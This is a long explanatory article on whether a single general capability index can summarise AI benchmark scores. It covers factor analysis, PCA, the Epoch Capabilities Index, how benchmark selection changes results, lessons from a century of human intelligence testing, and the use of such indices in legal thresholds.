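# Single general capability indices for AI: factor analysis of benchmarks, the choice of benchmarks, and use in legal definitions

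## Benchmarks, test batteries and the idea of one number

A general capability index is a single number for how capable an AI model is overall, computed from its scores on many tests. The idea comes from intelligence testing. More than a century ago, psychologists noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they developed factor analysis, a family of statistical methods, to describe what the tests have in common. AI models' scores show much the same pattern. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to do tasks such as answering questions and writing code) that scores well in mathematics usually scores well in programming and general knowledge too. When researchers apply factor analysis to such scores, they often find one dominant dimension. In a 2025 study for the European Commission, researchers proposed basing a legal threshold on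 that dimension.

### A table of scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. HellaSwag describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four continuations, only one of which is sensible, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores for 591 models, and the average model got 72% on HellaSwag and 18% on GSM8K. A percentage therefore means little until one knows how hard the benchmark is.

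A battery is a set of benchmarks that someone analyses together. Write the results down with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and you have a score matrix. Here is a small invented one, in percentages of correct answers:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Model C | 60 | 40 | 75 |
| Model D | 80 | 75 | 70 |

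Correlation measures how closely two columns of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the models that beat the average in mathematics also tend to beat the average in programming, the correlation is positive. It is 1 when plotting one column against the other gives a rising straight line. At 0 there is no such tendency in either direction, and below 0 the models that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other. A hard benchmark and an easy one can correlate perfectly even though their scores differ.

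In the invented table, mathematics and programming correlate at 0.95, mathematics and knowledge at 0.79, and programming and knowledge at only 0.56. Models B and C show why the last figure is lower. B is the better programmer of the two and knows a good deal less. (Four models are far too few to establish anything, of course. They only make the arithmetic easy to check.)

All three correlations are positive. This pattern, in which every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively, is called the positive manifold. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a paper on a widely used intelligence test, lists it among the most replicated findings in psychology. The positive manifold is a tendency across a group, and individuals can depart from it widely.

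Real score matrices are messier than the invented one, mainly because many scores are missing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, assembled results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, and could fill only 42% of the cells. Developers stop running new models on old benchmarks, and old models came out before the new benchmarks existed. Each correlation therefore uses only the models with scores on both benchmarks, which in Krakauer's analysis could be as few as five.

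### Spearman's schoolchildren

The practice of inferring a single hidden quantity from correlated scores goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. For *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he tested children at a village school and a boys' preparatory school. For the preparatory school he had examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, a ranking in music, and his own measurements of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. All fifteen correlations between pairs of these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between pitch and music.

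Spearman was struck most by how orderly the correlations were. Classics had the highest correlations with the other school subjects, followed by French, English and mathematics. Pitch discrimination, which is not a school subject, correlated with them in the same order: 0.66 with classics, 0.65 with French, 0.54 with English and 0.45 with mathematics. Roughly this pattern would appear if every measure drew on one shared factor, each to a different degree, and otherwise on something specific to itself. Two measures would then correlate strongly when both drew heavily on the shared factor, and a measure that drew heavily on it would have some of the highest correlations with every other measure.

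Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity have in common "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". The words in brackets are a large concession, because they allow for more than one function. He also postponed any discussion of what this function might be, and wrote that the finding needed much more evidence before anyone could accept it as a general principle. His caution was justified, since the preparatory school supplied only 33 boys and his main pitch results used only the 22 who took music lessons. He also observed that the best musician in the school was far from outstanding in his studies, which shows how loose the tendency for abilities to go together is.

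Psychologists now call the shared quantity the general factor, or *g*. It is an unobserved variable that researchers infer, using a statistical model, from what all the tests in a battery share. Ilić and Gignac report from earlier research that, in human samples, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test performance (a measure of how much scores differ between test-takers).

### Models as test-takers

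Applying Spearman's approach to AI requires many different models that have all taken the same tests. Until a few years ago there weren't enough. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) explain that this changed when the number of capable language models grew rapidly and large public collections of tasks, such as BIG-bench and HELM, provided common tests. They analysed the results of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks, treating each model as a psychologist would treat a person. The correlations between tasks were largely positive, with a mean of 0.56. Two of the four researchers, Han Hao and Andrew Conway, had previously studied the structure of human intelligence.

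Ilić and Gignac repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with their 591 models and 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the mean was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 that is usual among people. Part of the gap may be due to the choice of tests, since similar tests correlate more strongly and the battery focused on language, knowledge and mathematics, with no spatial tests.

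It is also harder to decide what counts as a separate test-taker among models than among people, because anybody can download a published model, adjust it slightly and upload the result under a new name. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries from the public repository Hugging Face and discarded most of them as near-copies or no longer available. Their larger and smaller samples gave very similar results, which is reassuring on this point.

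The population of models is itself unusual in ways that cleaning the data can't fix. Krakauer points out that models aren't independent samples, because engineers build each one to improve on its predecessors. If a dataset includes both early and late models, the early ones will do badly on everything and the late ones will do well, which raises all the correlations. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. And unlike people who take vocabulary tests, models are built by laboratories that know the benchmarks in advance and optimise for them.

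### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"AI has a general factor" can mean that scores on different benchmarks correlate, that one number summarises them well, or that one underlying ability causes them. Writers switch between these meanings with little warning. Only the first two are statistical findings, which anyone with the score matrix can check.

It is well established that scores on different benchmarks correlate, though the strength varies a good deal by pair. Across a small number of models, Krakauer found a barely positive correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge.

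Tests can all correlate positively and still fall into distinct clusters, so positive correlations alone don't show that one number summarises the scores well. The usual measure is the share of the total variation in scores that a single dimension accounts for. This was 65.6% in Ilić and Gignac's sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a recent set of leading models. These shares are high by the standards of human testing, but they leave roughly a fifth to a third of the variation unexplained. The result also depends on which models and benchmarks are included. Burnell and colleagues, with their 29 models, judged that three factors described the scores better than one, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and basic text prediction.

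Averaging each row of the invented table gives 35 for Model A, about 52 for B, 58 for C and 75 for D. A buyer who knew nothing else would do well to follow this ranking. But a buyer who wanted a model for programming and used the averages to choose between B and C would pick C, even though B is better at programming.

A claim about a cause is different. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with thermometers. If you run a factor analysis on readings from a set of mediocre thermometers in many places, the single factor is temperature, a real property that makes all the readings rise and fall. An economic index is also a single number, but it only summarizes a situation. The index is high because companies are prospering, not the other way around. Factor analysis produces a number in either case, and you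 can't tell from the number alone which kind it is.

A closer look at the correlations may not settle whether a single general ability lies behind them. Van der Maas and colleagues describe a mathematical model in which a mind consists of many separate processes, each with its own upper limit, unrelated to the others. The processes help each other grow, as language and thinking do. The model contains no general ability, yet the finished abilities all correlate positively. If the helping effects are all equally strong, the model implies exactly the same pattern of joint variation as one in which a single factor drives every test to the same degree, so data on how scores vary together can't distinguish the two.

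*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) traces an older rival explanation to Godfrey Thomson, who challenged Spearman in 1916 by arguing that any test draws on a large sample of small mental elements. Two tests correlate simply because their samples overlap. On this view, *g* results from the correlations rather than causing them.

The possible causes are different for AI, and some can be tested. One is that later models are better at everything. Krakauer tested this by subtracting from each score what the model's release date alone would predict. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so progress over time explains some of the correlation, but most of it remains. The rest could come from shared design, shared training text, or something else. Ilić and Gignac found a very strong general factor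 but leave open whether the models display intelligence or mostly learned achievement.

An index can be useful even if its components share no common cause, as economic indices are. But whether there is a common cause matters when someone uses the index to infer performance on untested tasks. If one ability underlies all the scores, a rise in the index is good evidence of improvement on other tasks. If not, a developer can raise the index by training a model on the kinds of task in the battery, without improving its other capabilities.

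### Why the law is interested

Statutes now identify the most advanced models mostly by training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because better data and methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. A capability index measures performance more directly and is one candidate to replace or supplement a compute threshold.

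Ilić and Gignac's data suggest that such stand-ins can be imprecise. Across 577 models, general factor scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Parameter count is a common measure of size, though only one ingredient of training compute. Larger models tended to score higher, but many smaller models still outscored larger ones.

A statute needs a threshold, which a league table doesn't. Suppose a regulator uses the invented table and sets the threshold at an average of 55. Models C and D are over it. If the regulator then drops the knowledge benchmark, perhaps because its questions have leaked, the averages become 25, 47.5, 50 and 77.5. The order of the four models is the same, but C is now under the threshold, although C itself hasn't changed. The regulator could lower the threshold to compensate, but it would need a rule for how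 far to lower it, and that rule would determine whether a model like C is over the threshold.

Real indices are built to handle changes of scale better than a plain average does, and nobody would regulate on three benchmarks. But somebody still has to choose the battery, and competent people could choose differently. A different reasonable battery might not put the same models over the threshold.

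## How a general factor is computed, and why one nearly always appears

In the invented table, programming scores ran from 20 to 75 and knowledge scores only from 55 to 75, so differences in programming affected the models' averages far more. Nobody chose this weighting; it came from the wider spread of the programming scores. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to turn a score matrix into an index, evens out the spreads and then takes the weights from the correlations.

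### From a table to an index

PCA starts by standardising each column, which means subtracting the column's mean from each score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean. In the invented table, the mathematics scores have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 20.8, so Model D's 80 becomes 1.20. The knowledge scores have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 9.1, so D's 70 becomes 0.55. Every column now has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

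Next come the correlations, arranged in a square table called the correlation matrix:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Programming | 0.95 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Knowledge | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1 |

A weighted sum turns a model's three standardised scores into one number. PCA uses the weights that make this number vary most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling all the weights would increase the variance. These weights form the first eigenvector of the matrix, so multiplying the matrix by them gives the same weights, scaled up by a constant.

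For the invented table, the weights are 0.62 for mathematics, 0.58 for programming and 0.53 for knowledge. Multiplying the top row of the matrix by these weights gives 0.62 + 0.95 × 0.58 + 0.79 × 0.53, or 1.59, which is about 2.55 times 0.62. The other rows give the same ratio, apart from rounding. This ratio is the eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the new index. Three standardised columns have a total variance of 3, so the first principal component accounts for 2.55/3, or 85%, of the total variance.

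The last step is to multiply each model's standardised scores by the weights and add them up. Model A gets −1.96, B −0.44, C 0.60 and D 1.80. The order is the same as with the averages, but the spacing is different. The gap between B and C grew from a sixth of the distance between A and D to more than a quarter, because standardising increased the influence of the knowledge benchmark, on which C leads.

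Such an index also depends on which models are in the table. Zero is the average for that set, so adding twenty strong new models lowers the index of every old one. Setting a fixed threshold on this scale would require freezing the means, standard deviations and weights at some date.

The weights often matter less than one might expect from such an elaborate procedure. Krakauer ran a PCA on five well-known benchmarks, and all five weights fell between 0.44 and 0.46. Equal weights would each be 0.447, so the result was practically an average of the standardised scores.

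### Shared and test-specific variance

PCA makes no distinction between variance that tests share and variance peculiar to one of them, such as luck, a quirk of format or some narrow skill. The common-factor model does. It splits each standardised score into two parts:

score = loading × factor + specific part

All the tests share the factor. Each test's specific part is uncorrelated with the factor and with the other specific parts, so two tests can correlate only through the factor. Their correlation must therefore equal the product of their loadings.

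That restriction makes it possible to calculate the loadings from the correlations. Among Spearman's preparatory-school boys, classics and French correlated at 0.83, classics and pitch discrimination at 0.66, and French and pitch discrimination at 0.65. Loadings of 0.92 for classics, 0.90 for French and 0.72 for pitch discrimination reproduce all three correlations. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, and the average share here is 73%. PCA on the same correlations gives 81%, because its component also includes some variance specific to individual tests.

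No single factor could have produced the correlations in the invented table. The squared loading of mathematics would have to be 0.95 × 0.79 / 0.56, or 1.34, and a factor can't account for 134% of a test's variance. PCA still returned a set of weights and a share of 85%. Four models are too few for this result to mean much, but it shows that PCA always gives an answer, even when a factor model visibly fails.

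The choice of method matters more when some tests are noisier than others. The statistician Radford Neal, commenting on *Factors of mental and physical abilities* by the blogger dynomight (2021), pointed out that the simple approach is equivalent to proper factor analysis only if every test has the same amount of noise. Noise here includes anything that affects only one test. Benchmarks are unlikely to meet this condition if one has thirty tasks and another has ten thousand.

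The percentages from the two methods also measure different things. The 79.4% from *One Capability or Many?* is the first principal component's share of total variance. In the same data, the first of three factors accounts for 74.5% of common variance, which is the variance that the three factors jointly explain. If the model had only one factor, that share would be 100% by definition. A claim that "the general factor explains 75%" could therefore mean very different things if it doesn't specify the type of variance and the number of factors.

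### When most of the scores are missing

Ordinary PCA needs a complete table, but most entries in AI score matrices are missing. *One Capability or Many?* dropped incomplete rows, which left 96 of 421 model configurations. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, instead filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. Dropping rows changes the population of models, and filling gaps from similar models can make the data look more orderly than they are.

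The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem by fitting a curve to whatever scores exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the method on this equation:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model should score 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above.

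Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark and a new model took only a hard one. The easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and the old model scored 73% on it, so the old model's capability is 1. A third model took both benchmarks. It scored 88% on the easy one, so its capability is 2, and 50% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is also 2. If the new model scored 73% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 3. Although the old and new models never took the same benchmark, we can now place the new one two units ahead.

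The example assumes that both slopes are 1, but Ho and colleagues estimated the slopes together with the capabilities and difficulties. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

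A benchmark's slope shows how sharply its scores separate models whose capability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty on the current ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better within that range. Well outside it, models score near 0% or 100% on ARC-AGI, so their scores barely differ.

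The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predictions, unchanged. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties and doubling the slopes doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has an estimated capability of 2.65.

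Epoch AI now makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes average 1 (as a geometric mean), then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These choices are conventions and don't affect the ranking, but they make a score of 145 meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

The current version also replaces the single best fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. The two anchor models are exceptions because their values are fixed by definition. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's index can shift slightly when other models get new scores, since one calculation produces all the values.

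The curve assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but guessing alone earns about 25% on a four-option test, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The calculation also uses the available scores without adjustment, although developers can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit the resulting bias by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards.

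The most important assumption here is that each model has only one C. Undoing the S-curve turns the equation into α × C − α × D, a straight line in C. This is a one-factor model with the slope α in place of the loading. The ECI therefore assumes a single dimension and can't be independent evidence that one exists. Ho and colleagues say that a single number doesn't really capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity.

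On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions from this simplification accounted on average for 71% of the variation in actual scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves working out where a picture was taken.

### Positive correlations guarantee a general component

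All three weights in the invented table were positive. The first-component weights in Epoch AI's PCA were also positive, and the twelve largest were between 0.19 and 0.30. This shared sign follows from the positive manifold by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies to matrices with positive entries, so it is not a separate discovery about the benchmarks.

If all the tests in a correlation matrix correlate positively, the weights that maximise the variance of the weighted sum all have the same sign, given a fixed sum of squared weights. The variance of a weighted sum of standardised scores is the sum of the squared weights plus, for each pair of tests, twice the product of their two weights and their correlation. A pair with one positive and one negative weight therefore reduces the variance. Making every negative weight positive leaves the squares unchanged and makes each mixed pair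 add to the variance, while the other pairs contribute the same as before. Weights of mixed sign therefore can't maximise the variance. A weight of zero can't either, because moving a little weight onto a test that correlates with all the others would increase the variance.

Every positive manifold therefore has a first component with all-positive weights, whatever produced the correlations. Every later component must have both positive and negative weights, because it has to be uncorrelated with the first. For example, Epoch AI's second component has a weight of 0.42 on The Agent Company, a simulated workplace, and −0.35 on VideoMME, a test of video understanding. Some contrast of this kind was bound to appear, but which benchmarks fall on each side is informative.

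The size of the first component is also less independent of the correlations than it seems. Take K tests that all correlate at r. By symmetry they all get the same weight, and each row of the correlation matrix adds up to 1 + (K − 1)r, which is the eigenvalue. Total variance is K, so:

first component's share of total variance = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

| Correlation between tests | 3 tests | 6 tests | 12 tests | 30 tests |
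|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 50% | 45% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 83% | 82% | 81% |

The first principal component accounts for a larger share of the total variance when there are fewer tests, even if the correlations between tests are the same. With three tests that correlate at a modest 0.4, it accounts for 60%, which sounds like strong support for a general ability. With thirty such tests, it accounts for 42%. A common factor would account for 40% however many tests there were, and the excess is test-specific variance that PCA includes in the component.

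When the correlations differ, setting r to their average in the formula still gives a minimum for the first component's share of the variance. This is because the first component is chosen to have the most variance, and an equally weighted sum of the tests is one of the candidates. With twelve tests and an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, which is usual among people, the first component must account for at least 50 to 54% of the variance.

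The twelve benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* have a mean correlation of 0.79, for which the formula gives 81%, close to the observed 79.4%. The observed share is slightly below the supposed minimum because 0.79 is an average of rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. The ordinary correlations used to compute the component must average slightly less. Since the average correlation predicts the 79.4% almost exactly, that figure adds very little evidence beyond the fact that the benchmarks correlate strongly.

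### What the choice of tests does

If the first component summarises the correlations in a battery of tests, whoever picks the tests has a good deal of control over that component. Suppose there are two kinds of test, mathematics and language. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8, and tests of different kinds correlate at 0.4. One evaluator uses three tests of each kind, and another uses five mathematics tests and one language test.

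With three tests of each kind, every row of the correlation matrix adds up to 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4, or 3.8, which is also the largest eigenvalue. The first component accounts for 3.8/6, or 63%, of total variance, and the language tests together have half the weight. In the lopsided battery the largest eigenvalue is 4.43, so the share rises to 74%, but the single language test has only about 10% of the weight. The second evaluator's factor explains more of the variance even though it mostly measures mathematics, so a larger variance share doesn't show that a factor is more general.

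Now take two models. One is a standard deviation above average on every mathematics test and average in language, and the other is the reverse. The table gives each model's index in standard deviations of that index:

| | Three mathematics, three language | Five mathematics, one language |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share of total variance | 63% | 74% |
| Language tests' share of the weights | 50% | 10% |
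| Second eigenvalue | 1.40 | 0.77 |
| Index of the model strong in mathematics | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Index of the model strong in language | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The models tie under the balanced battery, but the mathematical model is far ahead under the lopsided one, where any threshold between 0.12 and 1.03 would separate them. The models are the same in both cases and both evaluators calculated correctly, so the difference comes from the choice of battery.

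Switching from PCA to a factor model wouldn't help. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.89 for the five mathematics tests and 0.45 for the language test reproduces every correlation in the lopsided battery exactly, even though the example was built with two kinds of ability. The usual formula for estimating a model's position on the factor would then give the language test only about 2% of the weight, because it treats most of that test's variance as specific to that test. In the balanced battery no single factor fits, because high loadings for both kinds of test would imply a correlation of 0.8 between mathematics and language tests instead of 0.4.

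The ECI has a similar weakness, which Ho and colleagues themselves describe. Splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately roughly doubles the weight of its content. The ECI draws on item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that normally uses answers to individual questions, where such a split would make no difference. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because those answers aren't available for many benchmarks. As a result, a field counts for more if more benchmarks exist for it, and they suspect that their own set leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

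### How many factors to keep

PCA on K tests yields K components, so researchers need a rule for how many to retain. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component below that threshold accounts for less variance than a single standardised test, which has a variance of 1, and so is a poor summary of the tests.

In the two-block example, the second eigenvalue is 1.40 for the balanced battery and 0.77 for the lopsided one, so Kaiser's rule gives two dimensions for the first and one for the second. A researcher with only the lopsided data would report that mathematics and language form a single dimension.

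Kaiser's rule also tends to keep too many factors, because chance alone produces eigenvalues above 1. If a hundred models received random scores on twelve tests, some of the tests would correlate slightly by chance, and PCA's first few components would capture those correlations and have eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis allows for this by generating many random tables with the same number of rows and columns as the real one and computing their eigenvalues. It keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the random eigenvalues of the same rank.

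*One Capability or Many?* analysed 96 complete rows of scores on twelve benchmarks. The cut-offs were 1.79 for the first component and 1.57 for the second, and the real eigenvalues were 9.53 and 0.91, so both rules kept one factor. However, a four-factor model scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit to the data with a penalty for complexity. In Epoch AI's data, parallel analysis showed one large component and a borderline second one.

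Such results may not mean that there is only one dimension. The eigenvalues must add up to the number of benchmarks, so a large first one leaves little for the rest. Here the first is 9.53 out of 12, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven, and the second would have needed almost two thirds of that to pass. The random tables contain no general factor, so their second eigenvalues are not limited in this way. When benchmarks are this strongly correlated, the test could easily miss a real but modest second ability.

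### A general factor without a general ability

None of this explains why the correlations are positive. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the computed component, from psychological *g*, a single capacity behind it. According to several theories of human intelligence, the first exists but the second does not.

Thomson's sampling theory explains correlations between tests by the mental elements they share. If there are 100 independent elements and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random, two tests share 25 on average, half of what each uses, so they correlate at about 0.5. If one test uses 80 elements and another 45, they share 36 on average, and the correlation is 36/√(80 × 45), or 0.6.

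The same 0.6 is √0.8 × √0.45, a product of one number for each test. The common-factor model requires exactly this pattern, with the square root of each test's fraction as its loading. A single factor would therefore fit such data very well, even though none of the elements is general. To produce correlations of 0.79, each benchmark would have to draw on about 79% of the elements. That share is large, but perhaps not absurd for tests that all require an AI model to read a question, follow instructions and write a coherent answer.

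Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, treats the overlap as less random. They argue that many kinds of tests rely on a limited set of executive processes, such as keeping information in mind and resisting distraction, as well as on processes specific to each test's field. Strength in the specific processes can't make up for a failure in an executive one, so the executive processes act as bottlenecks. In their theory, scores rise and fall together because many tests share these bottlenecks, none of which is general intelligence.

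Under mutualism, van der Maas and his colleagues' theory that abilities help each other grow, even two abilities can become strongly correlated. For example, two abilities might have uncorrelated natural limits, with each ability ending up at its own limit plus half the other's final level. Solving the two equations shows that each final level is proportional to that ability's own limit plus half the other's limit. If the limits have equal variance, the final levels correlate at 0.8.

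In AI, a general factor could also appear because companies choose what their models should be good at, an explanation with no close equivalent in psychology. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, from a "contingent" one, in which developers must work on each ability separately but improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component in its analysis as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its Claude models haven't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

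Those who believe in a real common cause reply that a single cause can be complex. In the comments on dynomight's essay, tailcalled compares *g* to temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all warm an object, and its temperature has the same effects whichever of them warmed it. Similarly, *g* could be the sum of many influences that each improve performance on all mental tasks. If so, the discovery that hundreds of genes affect intelligence would not be evidence against a common cause.

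With this reply, both sides accept that there are many small causes, but they disagree about which tests each one affects. Tailcalled holds that at least some causes affect every test, roughly in proportion to the test's loading, while in Thomson's theory each cause affects only the tests that draw on it. The sampling example shows that correlations can't settle this, so tailcalled looks to other evidence, including a genetic study that checked whether particular variants affect different abilities in the proportions a common cause would imply. Tailcalled is unsure that the study had enough data to detect small departures from those proportions.

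Another way to tell the views apart is to look at the effects of practice. Training for one test raises the score on it, and tailcalled argues that the gain doesn't carry over to other tasks, whereas a rise in *g* would improve performance on all of them. AI developers can run a similar experiment much more easily than psychologists can, by training a model on one kind of task and measuring its performance on others.

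People outside the AI companies have fewer options. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose answers haven't leaked into training data, then checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they don't know what would count as unusual for a model.

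## What a century of human testing shows about changing the battery

In 1927 Spearman argued that the general factor hardly depends on which tests are chosen, provided they are many and varied. He called this the indifference of the indicator. It follows from the common-factor model, because when you add up many tests, their specific parts mostly cancel out, leaving mainly the shared factor. Two psychologists with quite different collections of tests should then measure nearly the same thing.

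How many tests is enough? Suppose that every test correlates at 0.4 with every other test, and that two batteries have K tests each and none in common. Their total scores then have this correlation:

K × 0.4 / (1 + (K − 1) × 0.4)

That comes to 0.57 with two tests per battery, 0.84 with eight and 0.95 with thirty.

Adding tests doesn't help if each battery is narrow. With the correlations from the earlier example (0.8 within mathematics or language, 0.4 between them), the total scores on a mathematical battery and a linguistic one would never correlate above 0.5, however many tests each contained. Jensen (1986), in *g*, claimed that the general factor agrees across batteries "provided the tests are fairly numerous and varied".

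Not everyone accepted even this version. Floyd, Shands and colleagues (2009), in *The dependability of general-factor loadings*, report that the psychologist John Horn called general factors hodgepodges of distinct abilities. John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 datasets, believed in a general factor but thought its character depended partly on what went into it.

### Moving a test from one battery to another

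Putting the same test into several batteries shows whether its loading on the general factor depends on the other tests. Robert Thorndike did this in 1987 with 65 tests that the US Army Air Forces had used to select aircrew. As Floyd and colleagues describe the study, he divided 48 of the tests into six batteries of eight, then added each of the other 17 to every battery in turn, which gave him six sets of 17 loadings. The correlations between sets ranged from 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.85, though *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) reports the median as 0.83. A typical test's loading had a standard deviation of 0.07 across the six batteries, so a test that loaded at 0.60 in one might well load at 0.53 or 0.67 in another.

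In 1994, Arthur Jensen and Li-Jen Weng examined how the general factor changes when the tests stay the same but the method of extracting it changes. They used artificial correlation tables, for which they knew the true general factor, and real results on 24 tests. For the 24 tests, the rank correlations between the loadings produced by ten different methods averaged 0.91, and the lowest was 0.79.

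Agreement between methods is largely a mathematical necessity. Johnson and colleagues cite a 1938 theorem under which two weighted sums of the same tests approach a correlation of 1 if the tests all correlate positively and all the weights are positive. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, adds that Jensen and Weng left the first principal component out of their check against known factors. The omission matters because about half of the exploratory analyses in a survey of intelligence research used that component as the general factor.

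Floyd and colleagues varied the tests, the method and the size of the battery together. They used results from 1,409 Americans aged 20 to 39 on a large commercial battery, the Woodcock–Johnson III. They tracked seven tests of different abilities and randomly divided the other 39 measures into five batteries of seven or eight. They also drew thirty overlapping batteries of eight, and cut all of these batteries to four tests and then to two.

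Some tests' loadings on the general factor barely changed when the other tests in the battery did. Concept Formation, a reasoning test, had loadings between 0.69 and 0.73 in the five larger batteries (using a common-factor method). But Visual Matching, a speed test, had a loading of 0.70 in a battery with four other speed tests and 0.45 in a battery with no others. With only two tests per battery, its loading ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. The average share of total variance that the general factor explained rose slightly as the batteries shrank, from 46% with eight tests to 50% with two.

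Floyd and colleagues nevertheless concluded that loadings are remarkably dependable. Their highest coefficient was 0.99 out of 1, from the thirty overlapping batteries without PCA, but it describes loadings averaged over all thirty batteries, three sizes and two methods. For a single loading from a single battery, differences between the tests themselves accounted for 71% of the variance. In the five batteries with no tests in common, those differences accounted for only 42%.

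### Giving the same people several batteries

Stable loadings are only indirect evidence that two batteries measure the same thing. Johnson and colleagues tested this directly, using three batteries that the same 436 adults had taken. Most were twins raised apart, or the twins' spouses and relatives, and each had come for a week of psychological and medical tests.

The three batteries came from developers with different ideas about intelligence. The Comprehensive Ability Battery, with 14 tests in this study, emphasises verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning. The Hawaii Battery, with 17 tests, has more tasks involving rotating shapes and hidden patterns. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale has 11 tests, and people taking it usually have to produce answers instead of picking them from a list.

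For each battery, Johnson and colleagues built a two-level model. Groups of similar tests defined narrower factors, such as memory or spatial ability, and the narrower factors defined a general factor. The estimated correlations between the three general factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. When they replaced the three general factors with one for all 42 tests, the model fitted the data practically as well.

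The batteries were somewhat more alike than their names suggest. Each contained a vocabulary test, and those three tests had almost identical loadings of 0.81 or 0.82. But the questions differed, and the correlations between the general factors stayed high when Johnson and colleagues changed which tests belonged to which narrower factors. The sample also included 128 pairs of twins, whose scores aren't independent of each other. Johnson and colleagues expected this to make the model's fit look better than it was but to have little effect on the estimates.

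In *Still just 1 g* (2008), Johnson and two colleagues repeated the exercise with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. The seamen were similar in age and had a somewhat restricted range of ability, and the batteries had many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. Excluding one battery, all correlations between the general factors were at least 0.95.

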